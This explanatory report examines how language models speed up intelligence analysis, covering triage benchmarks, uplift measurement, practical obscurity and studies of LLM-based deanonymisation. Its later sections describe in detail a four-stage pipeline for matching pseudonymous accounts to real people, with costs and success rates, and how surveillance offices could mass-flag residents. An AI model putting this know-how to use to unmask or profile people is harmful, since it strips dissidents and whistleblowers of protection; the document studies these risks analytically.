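# Language Models in Intelligence Analysis: How Much They Speed It Up and What Refusals Prevent

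## What do intelligence analysts do, and how can a model's help be measured?

Intelligence analysts turn scattered information about people, organisations and events into an assessment that someone can act on. Armies, spy services and police forces employ them, as do banks, human rights groups and newspapers under other job titles. Much of the work is reading, which includes finding the relevant documents, translating them, and noting who appears in them and how the names connect. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of that reading. The time and money this saves matter to a newsroom with a small staff, and at least as much to people whom a government would like to watch but has so far lacked the staff to watch.

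### The intelligence cycle

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024) divide it into planning and direction (often just called "tasking"), collection, processing, analysis, and dissemination (or reporting). They add that real inquiries return to earlier phases. As a harmless example, suppose a tanker runs aground, its operating company has an address in one country and directors in another, and a newspaper wants to know who owns it.

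At a newspaper, tasking is the editor's question. Its wording matters because "who owns the company" and "who controls it" may have different answers. A model can suggest sub-questions, but someone at the newspaper still has to decide what to find out and how sure to be before printing.

Next the reporters collect company filings, ship registers, court judgments and old press coverage. Analysts use such material to produce open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information, including any database that a buyer can pay for. State services also draw on human sources, imagery and intercepted signals. A model with a search tool can do part of the open-source collecting, but it cannot fetch a share register that exists only on paper in a provincial office or persuade a former employee to give an interview.

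Processing makes the collected material usable. Someone translates the Greek filings, turns scans into searchable text, puts names and dates into a table and works out that three spellings of a name refer to one director. According to Nitzl and colleagues, the main difficulty is that more material arrives than anyone can process in a reasonable time. Analysts therefore need document triage, which means sorting a large body of documents to decide which ones to examine and in what order. In the tanker case, the reporters may face hundreds of pages of routine accounts and two pages that record a transfer of shares.

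Language models fit this phase best, as a demonstration system used in the Nitzl study shows. An ordinary database search ranks texts by how often the search words occur, so the analyst has to break a question into keywords, which loses information. The language-model search took the whole question, handled different transliterations of the same Arabic name, and returned an answer with the passages behind it. The system also summarised each paragraph in a sentence, and a separate component tagged people, places, organisations and dates.

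Triage requires judgment. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which grew out of workshops with security and technology experts in Washington and Canberra, describes it as weighing each new item against what the analyst already knows and argues. Some practitioners at the workshops worried about a system that filtered too well. Analysts build expertise partly by reading things that turn out to be only loosely relevant, and measuring only the time a model saves would miss the loss of that expertise.

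In the analysis phase, the reporter decides whether a name on three boards belongs to one man or three, whether the listed shareholder is standing in for somebody else, and which of two contradictory filings to believe. A model can propose links and list rival explanations. Participants in the SCSP workshops, held in late 2023 and early 2024, thought the systems of the time could not spot truly new connections, but that was opinion. In a test of the German demonstrator, also an old system by now, the researchers included two trick questions whose correct answers were "none" and "nothing". The search got both wrong because it always found some passage that could pass for an answer. In the tanker case, the equivalent error would be to confidently name an owner whom no document identifies.

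Reporting produces a published story or, in an agency, a written brief. A model can draft either. The editor reads the draft and asks a new question, such as who lent the owner the money, which starts the cycle again.

Another method, pattern-of-life analysis, means working out a person's or group's routines, places and contacts from repeated observations over time. It rarely comes up with a shipping company, though reporters do something similar when they chart a vessel's port calls over a year. Applied to a person, it reveals where they live, work and worship, and who their friends are. Intelligence agencies have "targeters" whose work relies on this kind of analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes their job as to "find" and "fix", which means identifying a person or thing of interest and understanding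 why it matters, then locating it at a specific place and time.

### Cost as a form of privacy

Most people have never hidden the facts that such a file would contain, but finding and combining them was too much work for anyone to do. The protection this gives people is called practical obscurity.

The phrase became prominent through a case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1989. A CBS correspondent and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal record summary, or "rap sheet", of Charles Medico, whose family company had alleged ties to organised crime. The Court refused disclosure on privacy grounds, even though arrests and convictions are public events that court records usually document. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes "a vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country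 and a computerised summary in one place. The summary contains the same facts, but the searcher no longer has to assemble them.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated the cost of that labour. It started from *United States v. Jones*, in which police had tracked a car for 28 days with a GPS device, and from Justice Alito's remark in that case that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "practical". It estimated that one FBI agent on foot cost about $50 an hour, and that a team of five, enough to follow someone continuously without detection, cost about $250 an hour. Soltani, quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said GPS tracking was 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow a suspect. The essay proposed a rough legal rule that a new technique violates an expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth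 as much as the old one or less.

Their figures cover only the cost of acquiring the location data. They openly leave out the cost of reviewing and using it. That is a fair simplification for comparing tracking methods, but the cost of review provided much of the remaining protection. A device can log every stop a car makes for a month at almost no cost, but a person then has to work out what the stops mean. Language models affect this review cost. Anthropic argues that what protects people from targeting in general is "not secrecy so much as cost", because much of the data is already online, for sale or in the hands of a hostile service, while the analysts who could search and correlate it have been expensive. Even when analysis is cheap, information that nobody recorded stays out of reach.

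Developers' most visible safeguard against misuse is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests its developer classes as harmful, such as compiling a file on a dissident. To know how much a refusal protects anyone, we have to measure how much the model would have added to what the requester could do without it.

### Uplift and the evidence for it

Uplift is the usual term for the gain in speed, scale or quality that a person gets from using a model, compared with the best alternative they would otherwise have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases in which the company caught people abusing its models, applies the term to harm. There, uplift means how much more damage someone did with AI than they would have done without it, in speed, scale and depth.

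Under either definition, the measured uplift depends largely on what the model is compared with. A comparison with no tools at all would overstate the benefit, because the newspaper already has a search engine, machine translation and perhaps a subscription to a corporate database, and a security service may have custom software, many clerks and access to another company's model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of this kind, and found that comparison groups varied widely. Some had basic internet search, while others had human experts or rival software. Two studies of the same model can therefore report quite different uplift without either being wrong.

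The simplest evidence to gather comes from a capability test, which scores a model's output on a task it does alone. Anthropic built one from 200 bundles of simulated social media posts, set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, and asked models which accounts belonged to the same person. The score was the harmonic mean of precision (P), the share of the matches a model reports that are correct, and recall (R), the share of true matches that it finds. The formula is 2PR/(P+R). A model that declared every pair a match would have perfect recall but still score poorly, because its precision would be very low and the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values.

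Researchers can rerun a test like this on each new model, so it is useful for tracking trends and for comparing closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It may also understate what a model can do with better tools and a human partner. But no person takes part, so the test can't show how much a model helps one, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tests do not measure uplift directly. The company does observe that one model took about 11 minutes on a bundle that a human would need about 2.5 hours just to read. That comparison sets machine time against estimated reading time and leaves out preparing the data and checking the verdict, both of which could take a while in a real inquiry.

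In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and the difference between the groups' results estimates the model's effect. Nitzl and colleagues ran one with 29 soldiers, who had half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news texts. Both groups used the same interface, with the AI functions switched off for the control group. The soldiers with AI scored higher, but everyone had the same half-hour, so the trial measured quality under time pressure and could not measure speed separately. Nitzl and colleagues nonetheless infer a "massive time saving" because seven experts working without AI had taken 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. That comparison does not show that AI saved time, because the experts had no time limit, while the control group also worked without AI and had to finish in half an hour.

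Trials of misuse have deeper problems, which Paskov and colleagues documented well in their interviews. Researchers cannot recruit actual secret policemen, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and resources. A trial usually covers one way of doing the job, so finding no uplift does not rule out uplift with other methods. Members of the control group can secretly use a chatbot. The model may change partway through; one interviewee said the same model began refusing far more often than it had when the team designed the study. Users also keep getting better at using these systems, so results go out of date.

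A trial's results also depend on who agrees to take part. In a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported growing selection effects among participants. It attributed this mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, and said a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. If the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it, a trial will miss some of the largest effects.

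Small samples are a further problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten novices at Los Alamos a standard genetic engineering exercise. Three of the five with AI completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without, but the groups were far too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Laboratory biology is very different from document work, but some of the team's advice on method applies to both. They recommend first defining an explicit threat model (who the user is, what resources they have, and what would count as success), then choosing a task that people mostly fail without the model, so that any uplift can be detected. They also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it at a laboratory bench. That gap is probably narrower in intelligence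 analysis, where the product is itself a text.

Observing real use provides evidence about actual hostile users, which trials lack. These users have their own targets and budgets and chose the tool themselves. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) relays one of Anthropic's cases, a religious affairs intelligence office in China that went from "many teams of analysts" to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. There is no control group, so nobody can say what the office would have managed with other software over the same period, and the monthly count doesn't measure how many of the investigations were right. Anthropic also describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so they can show that a kind of misuse happens, and sometimes how, but not how often.

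### From a faster task to a faster case

Whatever the source of a figure, it usually describes one task, such as reading, and a case consists of many. Take the time for the whole case as 1. Let p be the share of the work that the model accelerates and s the factor by which it does so. The untouched part still takes 1−p, the accelerated part now takes p/s, and so

overall speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s).

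Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose, for illustration, that the tanker inquiry takes ten hours, six of them spent reading, and that a model makes the reading ten times faster. The reading then takes 36 minutes, but the phone calls, the arguing over what the evidence means and the writing still take four hours. The total is 4.6 hours, so the whole inquiry is about 2.2 times faster. If the reporter also spends an hour checking the model's translations and quotations against the originals, the total rises to 5.6 hours and the speed-up falls to about 1.8 times.

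Even if reading were instantaneous, the inquiry would be at most 2.5 times as fast, because the other four hours of work would remain. Doubling the model's reading speed from ten times to twenty would raise the overall speedup, before checking, only from 2.2 to 2.3. Extending the same tenfold help to two more hours of the work would raise it to about 3.6. A claim of "ten times faster" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows what share of the job it applies to.

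The speed-up also depends on whether the user spends the hour checking the model's output. A newspaper that prints the wrong owner's name may face a libel suit, so it will spend the hour. A security service that faces few consequences for questioning the wrong man may well skip it. The same model would then speed up the careless user's work more, while other people would be harmed by the errors.

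### Why coverage can grow faster than speed

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they rarely do once part of it takes less time. According to Cunningham (2025), if a model makes a tenth of the work five times faster, output rises by 8.7% when the tasks have to stay in fixed proportions (Amdahl's case) and by 12% when workers can partly substitute one task for another.

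A May note from METR (2026) shows that the measured gain from AI depends on whether it is calculated from the work people did before AI or the work they do with it. In its first example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, an hour each, until AI halves the time for a code change. The old day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But the engineer responds by writing four documents and eight code changes, which would once have taken twelve hours, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, provided people divide their time sensibly. In a second example, a code change used to take five hours and AI makes coding five times as fast. The two measures then give gains of 67% and 200%, while the gain in value is 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less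 than the time it would once have taken.

A newspaper that investigates forty shipping companies because it now can does not gain forty times the value of investigating one. The value of surveillance to the watcher is a poor guide to what is at stake for the person watched. A file on a suspect's distant acquaintance may be nearly worthless to the agency that compiles it, but the acquaintance still loses their practical obscurity.

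The number of people an organisation can cover equals its analysts' total hours divided by the hours each target takes. Ten analysts working forty-hour weeks have 400 hours, enough for 40 ten-hour cases. If a model cuts each case to 5.6 hours, including an hour of checking, they can cover about 71, so coverage grows by the same factor as each analyst's speed. But the agency could also run the model on everyone in a dataset, overnight and in parallel, and have an analyst spend fifteen minutes on each resulting file. The same ten people could then get through 1,600 files a week, forty times as many as before. These numbers are also only illustrative. The analysts would not be doing the old job forty times faster, because the files would be less detailed and more of them would probably be wrong. Coverage would now be limited by how many minutes an analyst spends on each target.

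The Chinese office's thousands of investigations a month are a figure of this sort and do not measure one analyst's speed-up. Coverage alone also does not give an agency power over people. The agency still needs access to the data and officers to act on what the files contain, and Anthropic expects material constraints of that general kind to keep limiting many of the groups and states that models could otherwise help.

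## How much faster do models make reading, sorting and summarising documents?

Reading takes up much of the time in a case, so a language model could save the most time on document triage. Researchers have tested how accurately models triage documents, mostly with models that are now several generations old, but they have rarely timed analysts working with and without one. Any estimate of the speed-up is therefore partly calculated rather than measured, and it depends on which errors the user can accept.

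### The steps of triage, and what an error costs at each

Suppose someone leaks 100,000 internal documents from the tanker's operating company to the newspaper. A model first reads each document and labels it as relevant or irrelevant to who owns the ship. Wrongly rejecting a document is the more serious error, because nobody opens rejected documents and the newspaper may miss the whole story without noticing. A wrongly accepted document takes a reporter only a minute or so to dismiss.

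The model then gives each accepted document a priority score, so that the reporters open the most promising ones first. If it scores a document too low, the reporters get to it later. Under a deadline that can be as bad as rejecting the document, because the reporters stop before they reach the bottom of the pile.

Next, the model copies names, dates and events into a table, and errors at this stage carry over into later work. If two directors share a surname and the model records a payment under the wrong one, every later search for that director will return the payment.

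After that the model writes a summary, which the reporter reads in place of the document. If the summary drops a word like "allegedly", it can present a rumour as fact. Finally the model joins the summaries into a draft report with references. The draft may cite a real document for a claim it does not support, and the reporter can only find this out by opening the document and doing the reading that the model was meant to save.

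### A test on real security news

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similar sequence, using material from the daily work of a large technology company's threat intelligence team. The team's analysts read news and technical posts about cyberattacks, pick the ones worth pursuing, search for more and write reports for customers. For the triage test, experts had sorted 488 articles and scored their priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini (a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers), and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that the researchers trained further on the company's security data.

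The published ratios are consistent with a set containing 99 relevant articles, so we can convert them to counts. These are the results for the two untuned models. For the triage rows, the input was a short description of each incident.

| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles found | 98 of 99 | 90 of 99 |
| Articles passed on to the analyst, of 488 | 273 | 226 |
| Share of those that were relevant (precision) | 36% | 40% |
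| Priority score exactly right | 57% | 55% |
| Time to triage the whole set | 12 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Precision on technical traces of an attack | 82% | 85% |
| Precision on attack techniques | 28% | 35% |
| Recall on attack techniques | 23% | 18% |

Working from descriptions of the articles, GPT-4o missed almost none of the 99 relevant ones, but an analyst would still have to open the 273 it accepted. That is 44% fewer than before, or a speed-up of about 1.8 on this one step, which is modest given that the model went through the set in twelve minutes. With the full articles, GPT-4o missed none of the relevant ones but accepted 326 articles in total. Across all four models and both kinds of input, recall ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 and precision only from 0.27 to 0.40. The priority score matched the experts' exactly in 55 to 60% of cases.

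The company's analysts said that working through one incident typically takes them several hours. That time covers the whole job, and the study reports no human time for triage alone, so we can't calculate a speed-up.

The models had more trouble with extraction. They were fairly good at copying out technical traces such as file fingerprints and internet addresses, although one model mistook the identifier of a software change for the fingerprint of a malicious file, which could mislead an investigator. They did badly at inferring which technique from a standard catalogue an attacker had used. They were also much better at explaining how an attack worked than at describing who was behind it. On a five-point scale for relevance, GPT-4o averaged 3.7 for its accounts of the cause and 1.5 for its profiles of the attackers. The gap was smaller for o3-mini, which averaged 4.7 and 4.0. GPT-4o scored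 all the answers, including its own, after the researchers had calibrated it against human experts.

The company's analysts use an in-house system that checks a model's output against outside databases and passes the draft to human reviewers. On technical traces, the system raised precision by two to five percentage points, according to the study's table. The study's text gives 26 points, which the table does not support. The checks made extraction with GPT-4o take almost four times as long. But the system also found a fact about insecure routers that one expert reviewer had missed after reading several articles on the subject.

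GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, so these numbers are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models are probably much better at inferring techniques. Whether they would accept far fewer irrelevant articles is less certain, because that depends on what a particular team considers worth pursuing. Training GPT-4o on the company's own data, including articles its analysts had triaged, did not help, and its precision on the short descriptions fell from 36% to 34%.

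### Sorting compared with extracting names

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, July 2026) surveyed 74 studies and found a similar split between sorting and extracting. Its best figures come from an older test of seven chatbots on Twitter posts. GPT-4 reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.94 when deciding whether a post was about cybersecurity, and the open-weight GPT4All reached 0.90. All seven chatbots scored about 25% below software trained specifically to pick out names and other specific items.

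The survey treats the weakness at extraction as serious, because names and technical identifiers are most of what an analyst wants from such posts. This weakness is not, however, a limit on what an organisation can do.

An organisation can use a language model for sorting and a specialised program to tag names, as the German military demonstrator did. But Nitzl and colleagues report that three soldiers in their trial gave up on the name tags because the program had labelled people as places.

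Results also depend on how researchers design the test. The survey cites a multiple-choice exam on cybersecurity in which GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly and 30 human experts averaged 72%. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the same model assigned articles the right priority little more than half the time. Analysts rarely choose from four given answers, so the triage result is the better guide to their work.

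There is even less evidence on how often models invent content. Of the 48 studies that Palmieri and colleagues examined in detail for their survey, only one measured this for an open-source intelligence system. The rate was 4%, but the test material is private, so nobody else can rerun the test. The system also failed to finish 11% of its tasks. The survey concludes that models should help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting.

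### Summaries and first drafts

In *SmartBook*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a system that covers the later steps. It groups news articles into events, writes questions about each event, finds passages that answer them and summarises those passages with citations. They tried it on coverage of the war in Ukraine, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

An analyst with ten years' experience edited 94 of the summaries until they met professional standards, removing less than 2.5% of the text and spending most of the effort adding evidence. That suggests the summaries were usable first drafts, but the study did not time the editing or compare it with writing from scratch. An automated check of the citations also found that the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of sentences and that about 35% of citations were irrelevant. The study can't show whether the checker was too strict or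 the analyst let badly sourced sentences stand because they read well.

Ten intelligence analysts also tried the system, and all agreed that it would help them write such reports. They examined its sources closely at first but checked less as they grew used to it. By the end, three of the ten saw no need for further research before trusting its output. Some of the time that a model saves in practice will come from this reduced checking, which is a real gain only if the model is reliable enough to need less of it.

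### What security analysts asked for at work

In a ten-month trial at the cybersecurity firm eSentire, 45 analysts in Ireland and Canada could choose how to use ChatGPT-4, and they asked it more than 3,000 questions. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed the records and found that most questions concerned routine tasks such as interpreting technical data, editing text and analysing malicious code. Only 4% asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The analysts mostly wanted evidence and context for decisions they then made themselves.

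CSIRO takes this as a sign that models work best as support for human judgement, but it may equally reflect how much analysts trusted the model they had. The trial had no control group, and CSIRO's account gives no figure for time saved. However, each analyst asked only about seven questions a month, which suggests an upper limit on the time saved. If each answer had saved 15 minutes, an analyst would have saved about an hour and three quarters a month, roughly 1% of working time. We can infer little from the eSentire figures about the gain for an agency that runs a model over every incoming document, because it would use the model far more intensively.

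### The missing trials

No public trial appears to have timed working intelligence analysts on triage with and without a current model. The closest is the German experiment with soldiers, which measured the quality of work done in a fixed time. Soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and those without it scored 11.5. The gain came from questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the gas attack had injured. On questions that called for an argument, Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference. The AI group's probability estimates were closer to those of experts, but the group was no more confident in them. One of the four authors works for the tool's vendor. The experiment also used only 50 articles, few enough for an ordinary keyword search to handle.

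IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set out to fill part of this gap. According to IARPA's *REASON* page, the programme invited proposals in 2023 for software that would point analysts to overlooked evidence and weaknesses in their reasoning, somewhat as a grammar checker points out mistakes. An independent team would test whether the software improved reports. The page gives no results, and the programme aimed primarily to improve analysis and only secondarily to speed it up.

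Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, ran what they describe as a preliminary uplift study. They look beyond triage and expect models to combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents in a single system that an analyst can question. RAND's *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies shared libraries of standard tasks and fixed versions of test systems as ways to make such trials comparable. The opening remarks of *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), from the British security research centre CETaS, argue that AI can give analysts fast access to far more material but raises questions about validating sources. The claim about access is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result.

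Agencies have started using AI without waiting for trials. *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows* describes the agency's first intelligence report produced with AI and its plan for AI "co-workers" that would draft assessments, while officers keep the final judgement.

Law offers better evidence on speed, since lawyers also read long documents and have to cite them. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4, timed them and had graders mark the results blind. GPT-4 consistently made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. A later randomised trial of newer tools, described in LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), found significant gains in quality too. Intelligence analysts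 would probably also gain speed, but we can't tell from either trial how much faster they would get through a large pile of mostly irrelevant documents.

### Working through 100,000 documents

As an illustration, suppose that 1% of the 100,000 documents in the newspaper's leak are relevant, and that the model finds 90% of those (a recall of 0.9) and wrongly accepts 5% of the irrelevant ones (its false-alarm rate).

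- Of the 1,000 relevant documents, the model accepts 900 and loses 100.
- Of the 99,000 irrelevant ones, it accepts 5%, which is 4,950.
- The reporters therefore read 900 + 4,950 = 5,850 documents, of which 900/5,850, or about 15%, are relevant.

At a minute per document, reading everything would take about 1,670 hours and reading only the accepted documents takes about 98, so this step is 17 times faster. Uplift, however, depends on the best alternative. If a keyword search would have cut the pile to 20,000 documents, using the model is only about 3.4 times faster than using the search. This comparison doesn't yet account for how many relevant documents each method loses.

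The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, because irrelevant documents are so numerous.

| False-alarm rate | Documents to read | Share that are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,890 | 48% |
| 5% | 5,850 | 15% |
| 45% | 45,450 | 2% |

The last row uses roughly the rate that GPT-4o's results imply for the 488 security articles. Those articles were probably hard to sort, because a crawler for security news collects few that are obviously irrelevant. A leak full of canteen menus and holiday requests would be easier. Relevant articles were also much more common in that set, at about one in five. At that share, a filter with a recall of 0.9 and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 82%, so precision measured on one set of documents can't be assumed to hold for another.

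The 100 lost documents are harder to deal with than the false alarms. They are among 94,150 rejected documents, or about one in every 940. A reporter who checks 1,000 rejected documents will find one on average, and has about a one in three chance of finding none. The newspaper could lower the threshold for acceptance, but would then have more to read.

A fair comparison also has to allow for human error, because people who read documents for months get tired and miss things. In *LLMs outperforming humans in complex text analysis is good news for researchers*, Bermejo reports a study in which models analysed news articles more accurately than human coders, at lower cost. The security test treated expert judgement as the truth, so it counted any disagreement as the model's mistake, even where the expert was wrong.

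### Who can live with the errors

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for analysis at US intelligence agencies. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force intelligence unit, names three of them: objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. It notes that a model can give different answers to the same input and may invent a source, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did so. University of Virginia's *Testing Time* tested 13 models on data that change over time and found that they struggled to express uncertainty and to document how they had reached their conclusions.

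An agency that follows these standards can still use the filter. Its analysts read the 5,850 documents, discard the false alarms and cite only what they have opened, so they keep most of the time saved on triage. They save less time on drafting, because someone has to check each sentence against its source. The standards are less help with the 100 lost documents, since analysts can't cite documents that never reached them. If those documents contain the evidence against the favoured explanation, the report could be wrong even if every claim in it is sourced.

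Tracing a claim to its source doesn't show that the source is honest. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* describes "Curveball", an informant who fabricated claims about mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts accepted his reports and discounted contrary evidence. Even an accurate summary by a model would have repeated his fabrications. Open sources also contain fabrications, and in greater volume. In an experiment that Palmieri and colleagues cite, ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written fake reports to be genuine about as often as real ones.

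Suppose a police office runs the same filter over 100,000 residents' posts, one per person, to find people it regards as agitators. It flags 5,850 residents, and 4,950 of them are not agitators even by the office's own definition. An office that answers to a court or a free press has to spend the 98 hours checking who was wrongly flagged, while one that faces no consequences for false accusations can use the list unchecked. The unaccountable office can also tolerate missing 100 people, since it can run the filter again next month.

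Errors still create work for such an office if it wants to question everyone on the list. It needs officers for 5,850 interviews, and about 85% of those interviews will be wasted. But if a flag only leads to a denied passport or an entry in a file, acting on it takes almost no effort, and the office has little reason to want a more accurate model.

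## How well can models work out who someone is?

The police office in the last example already knew who had written each post. Whistleblowers and dissidents often write under pseudonyms, so an office that wants to act against them first has to work out who they are. Deanonymisation means connecting a pseudonymous account or record to a real person, or to another account of the same person. It is older than language models. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using a handful of films per person. But their method needed tables of titles, ratings and dates, and most of what people reveal about themselves online is in ordinary sentences. An investigator had to read those, which was worth the time for only a few people.

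*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this reading instead and found that they often can, at low cost. One weakness of the study, which is hard to avoid in this field, is that the people whose identities researchers can safely check are rarely the ones who hide most carefully.

### Checking the answers without exposing anyone

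A test of deanonymisation needs cases where the correct identity is already known. Researchers who unmask a truly anonymous account may harm its owner, and they usually can't confirm that they have found the right person.

Lermen and colleagues therefore started with people who had made their identities public. Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, link to their LinkedIn pages, where people post their careers under their real names. The researchers had a model remove details that directly identified the owners of these accounts, such as names, personal websites and social media handles. They kept employers, universities, cities, hobbies and the names of colleagues, because a pseudonymous user might mention the same things. Then they tested whether a model could match the accounts to the right LinkedIn pages.

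They also split individual Reddit accounts in two and tested whether a model could match the halves. In one version, they separated a person's posts in a large film forum from their posts in smaller film forums. In another, they separated older comments from newer ones and discarded a year of comments in between, so that the two halves would not discuss the same news. The test does not reveal anyone's real name, because the correct answer is only the other half of the same account.

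One experiment did involve people who expected anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and another researcher had already shown that a model could name some of them. Lermen and colleagues tested a model on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had no answer key and had to check by hand, so they could not be certain.

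### From posts to a name

In the simplest experiment, a model with web access received a summary of each stripped Hacker News account and searched for its owner. It named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its recall was 67% and its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

The model did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who asked for career advice, at 90% precision. The career posts were mostly about software jobs in general and rarely mentioned an employer or project that would distinguish the writer.

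When a model searches the web, it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to the search engine, so Lermen and colleagues also built a four-stage system that works on a fixed pool of candidates. Suppose the company that owns the tanker wants to know which employee runs a pseudonymous account about life on its ships.

In the first stage, extraction, a model reads the posts and notes whatever might help identify the writer, for example that he trained in Gdańsk, works on engines and has twin daughters. The system then searches by comparing these notes with similar notes on every candidate and keeps the closest few. This search is fast but crude, and the right person is often on the shortlist but not at the top. In the third stage, a model reasons about the shortlist and picks the most likely candidate. It can take into account that many employees work on engines but few have twins, or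 that one candidate was ashore in a month when the writer was at sea. In the last stage, calibration, the system attaches a confidence score to each match and gives no name when the score is too low. A stricter threshold produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are right.

Lermen and colleagues used this system to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 people with LinkedIn pages. They compared the system with an adaptation of the Netflix method.

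| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, meaning one wrong name in a hundred, the older method finds almost nobody and the full system finds 45.1% of the people. Most of that gain comes from the reasoning stage. Letting the model reason for longer also helped, since the system found 36.0% with less reasoning. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers' separate analysis of pool sizes gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision.

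The older method was at a disadvantage here because it was designed for tables of ratings. To use it on careers, the researchers had to reduce each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the older method on the original Netflix data, which is the kind of data the method was built for. The task was to find one user among 1,000 from a few slightly altered ratings. With eight ratings, the older method succeeded at least 98% of the time and the models did about equally well. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, the older method in 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on its settings, and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%. So models add little when the data are tidy and plentiful. Their main advantage is that they can use prose, which is how most people reveal who they are.

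People who have written more are much easier to identify. In the film-forum test, Lermen and colleagues' system matched only 8.5% of people at 90% precision. It matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned just one film in both halves of their account, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both. In the test that separated older comments from newer ones, the system had far more material, at least 100 comments on each side, and matched 67.3% of people.

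Finding someone also gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but only slowly. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates).

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the figure by about nine percentage points, and extending the line to a million candidates gives about 45%. A similar calculation for the older and newer Reddit comments gives about 35%. These are rough guesses, because the Hacker News line extends to a pool eleven times larger than any the researchers tested, and the Reddit line to one a hundred times larger. Both also assume that the right person is in the pool.

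### Why guarded people are harder to find

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their subjects were probably easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages from their profiles. Someone who does that has no reason to be careful in their posts, and may name their employer, complain about the local trains or mention a conference they spoke at. Removing the link afterwards does not change how openly they wrote.

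Split accounts have a similar problem, because the person who wrote both halves thought of them as one account. A person with something to hide may keep a second account for a single subject and never mention a job or a city there, leaving the extraction stage with very little to extract.

*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) used a less selective sample of 43 volunteers in Switzerland, recruited without regard to how visible they were online. The system started from simulated phone location data rather than text, but its final step was also to find a name on the public web. It offered 19 names, of which 18 were right, so it identified 42% of the volunteers. The researchers could find enough public information to identify only 25 of the 43. An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. The cost per correct name was about $5.35, close to that in the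 Hacker News experiment.

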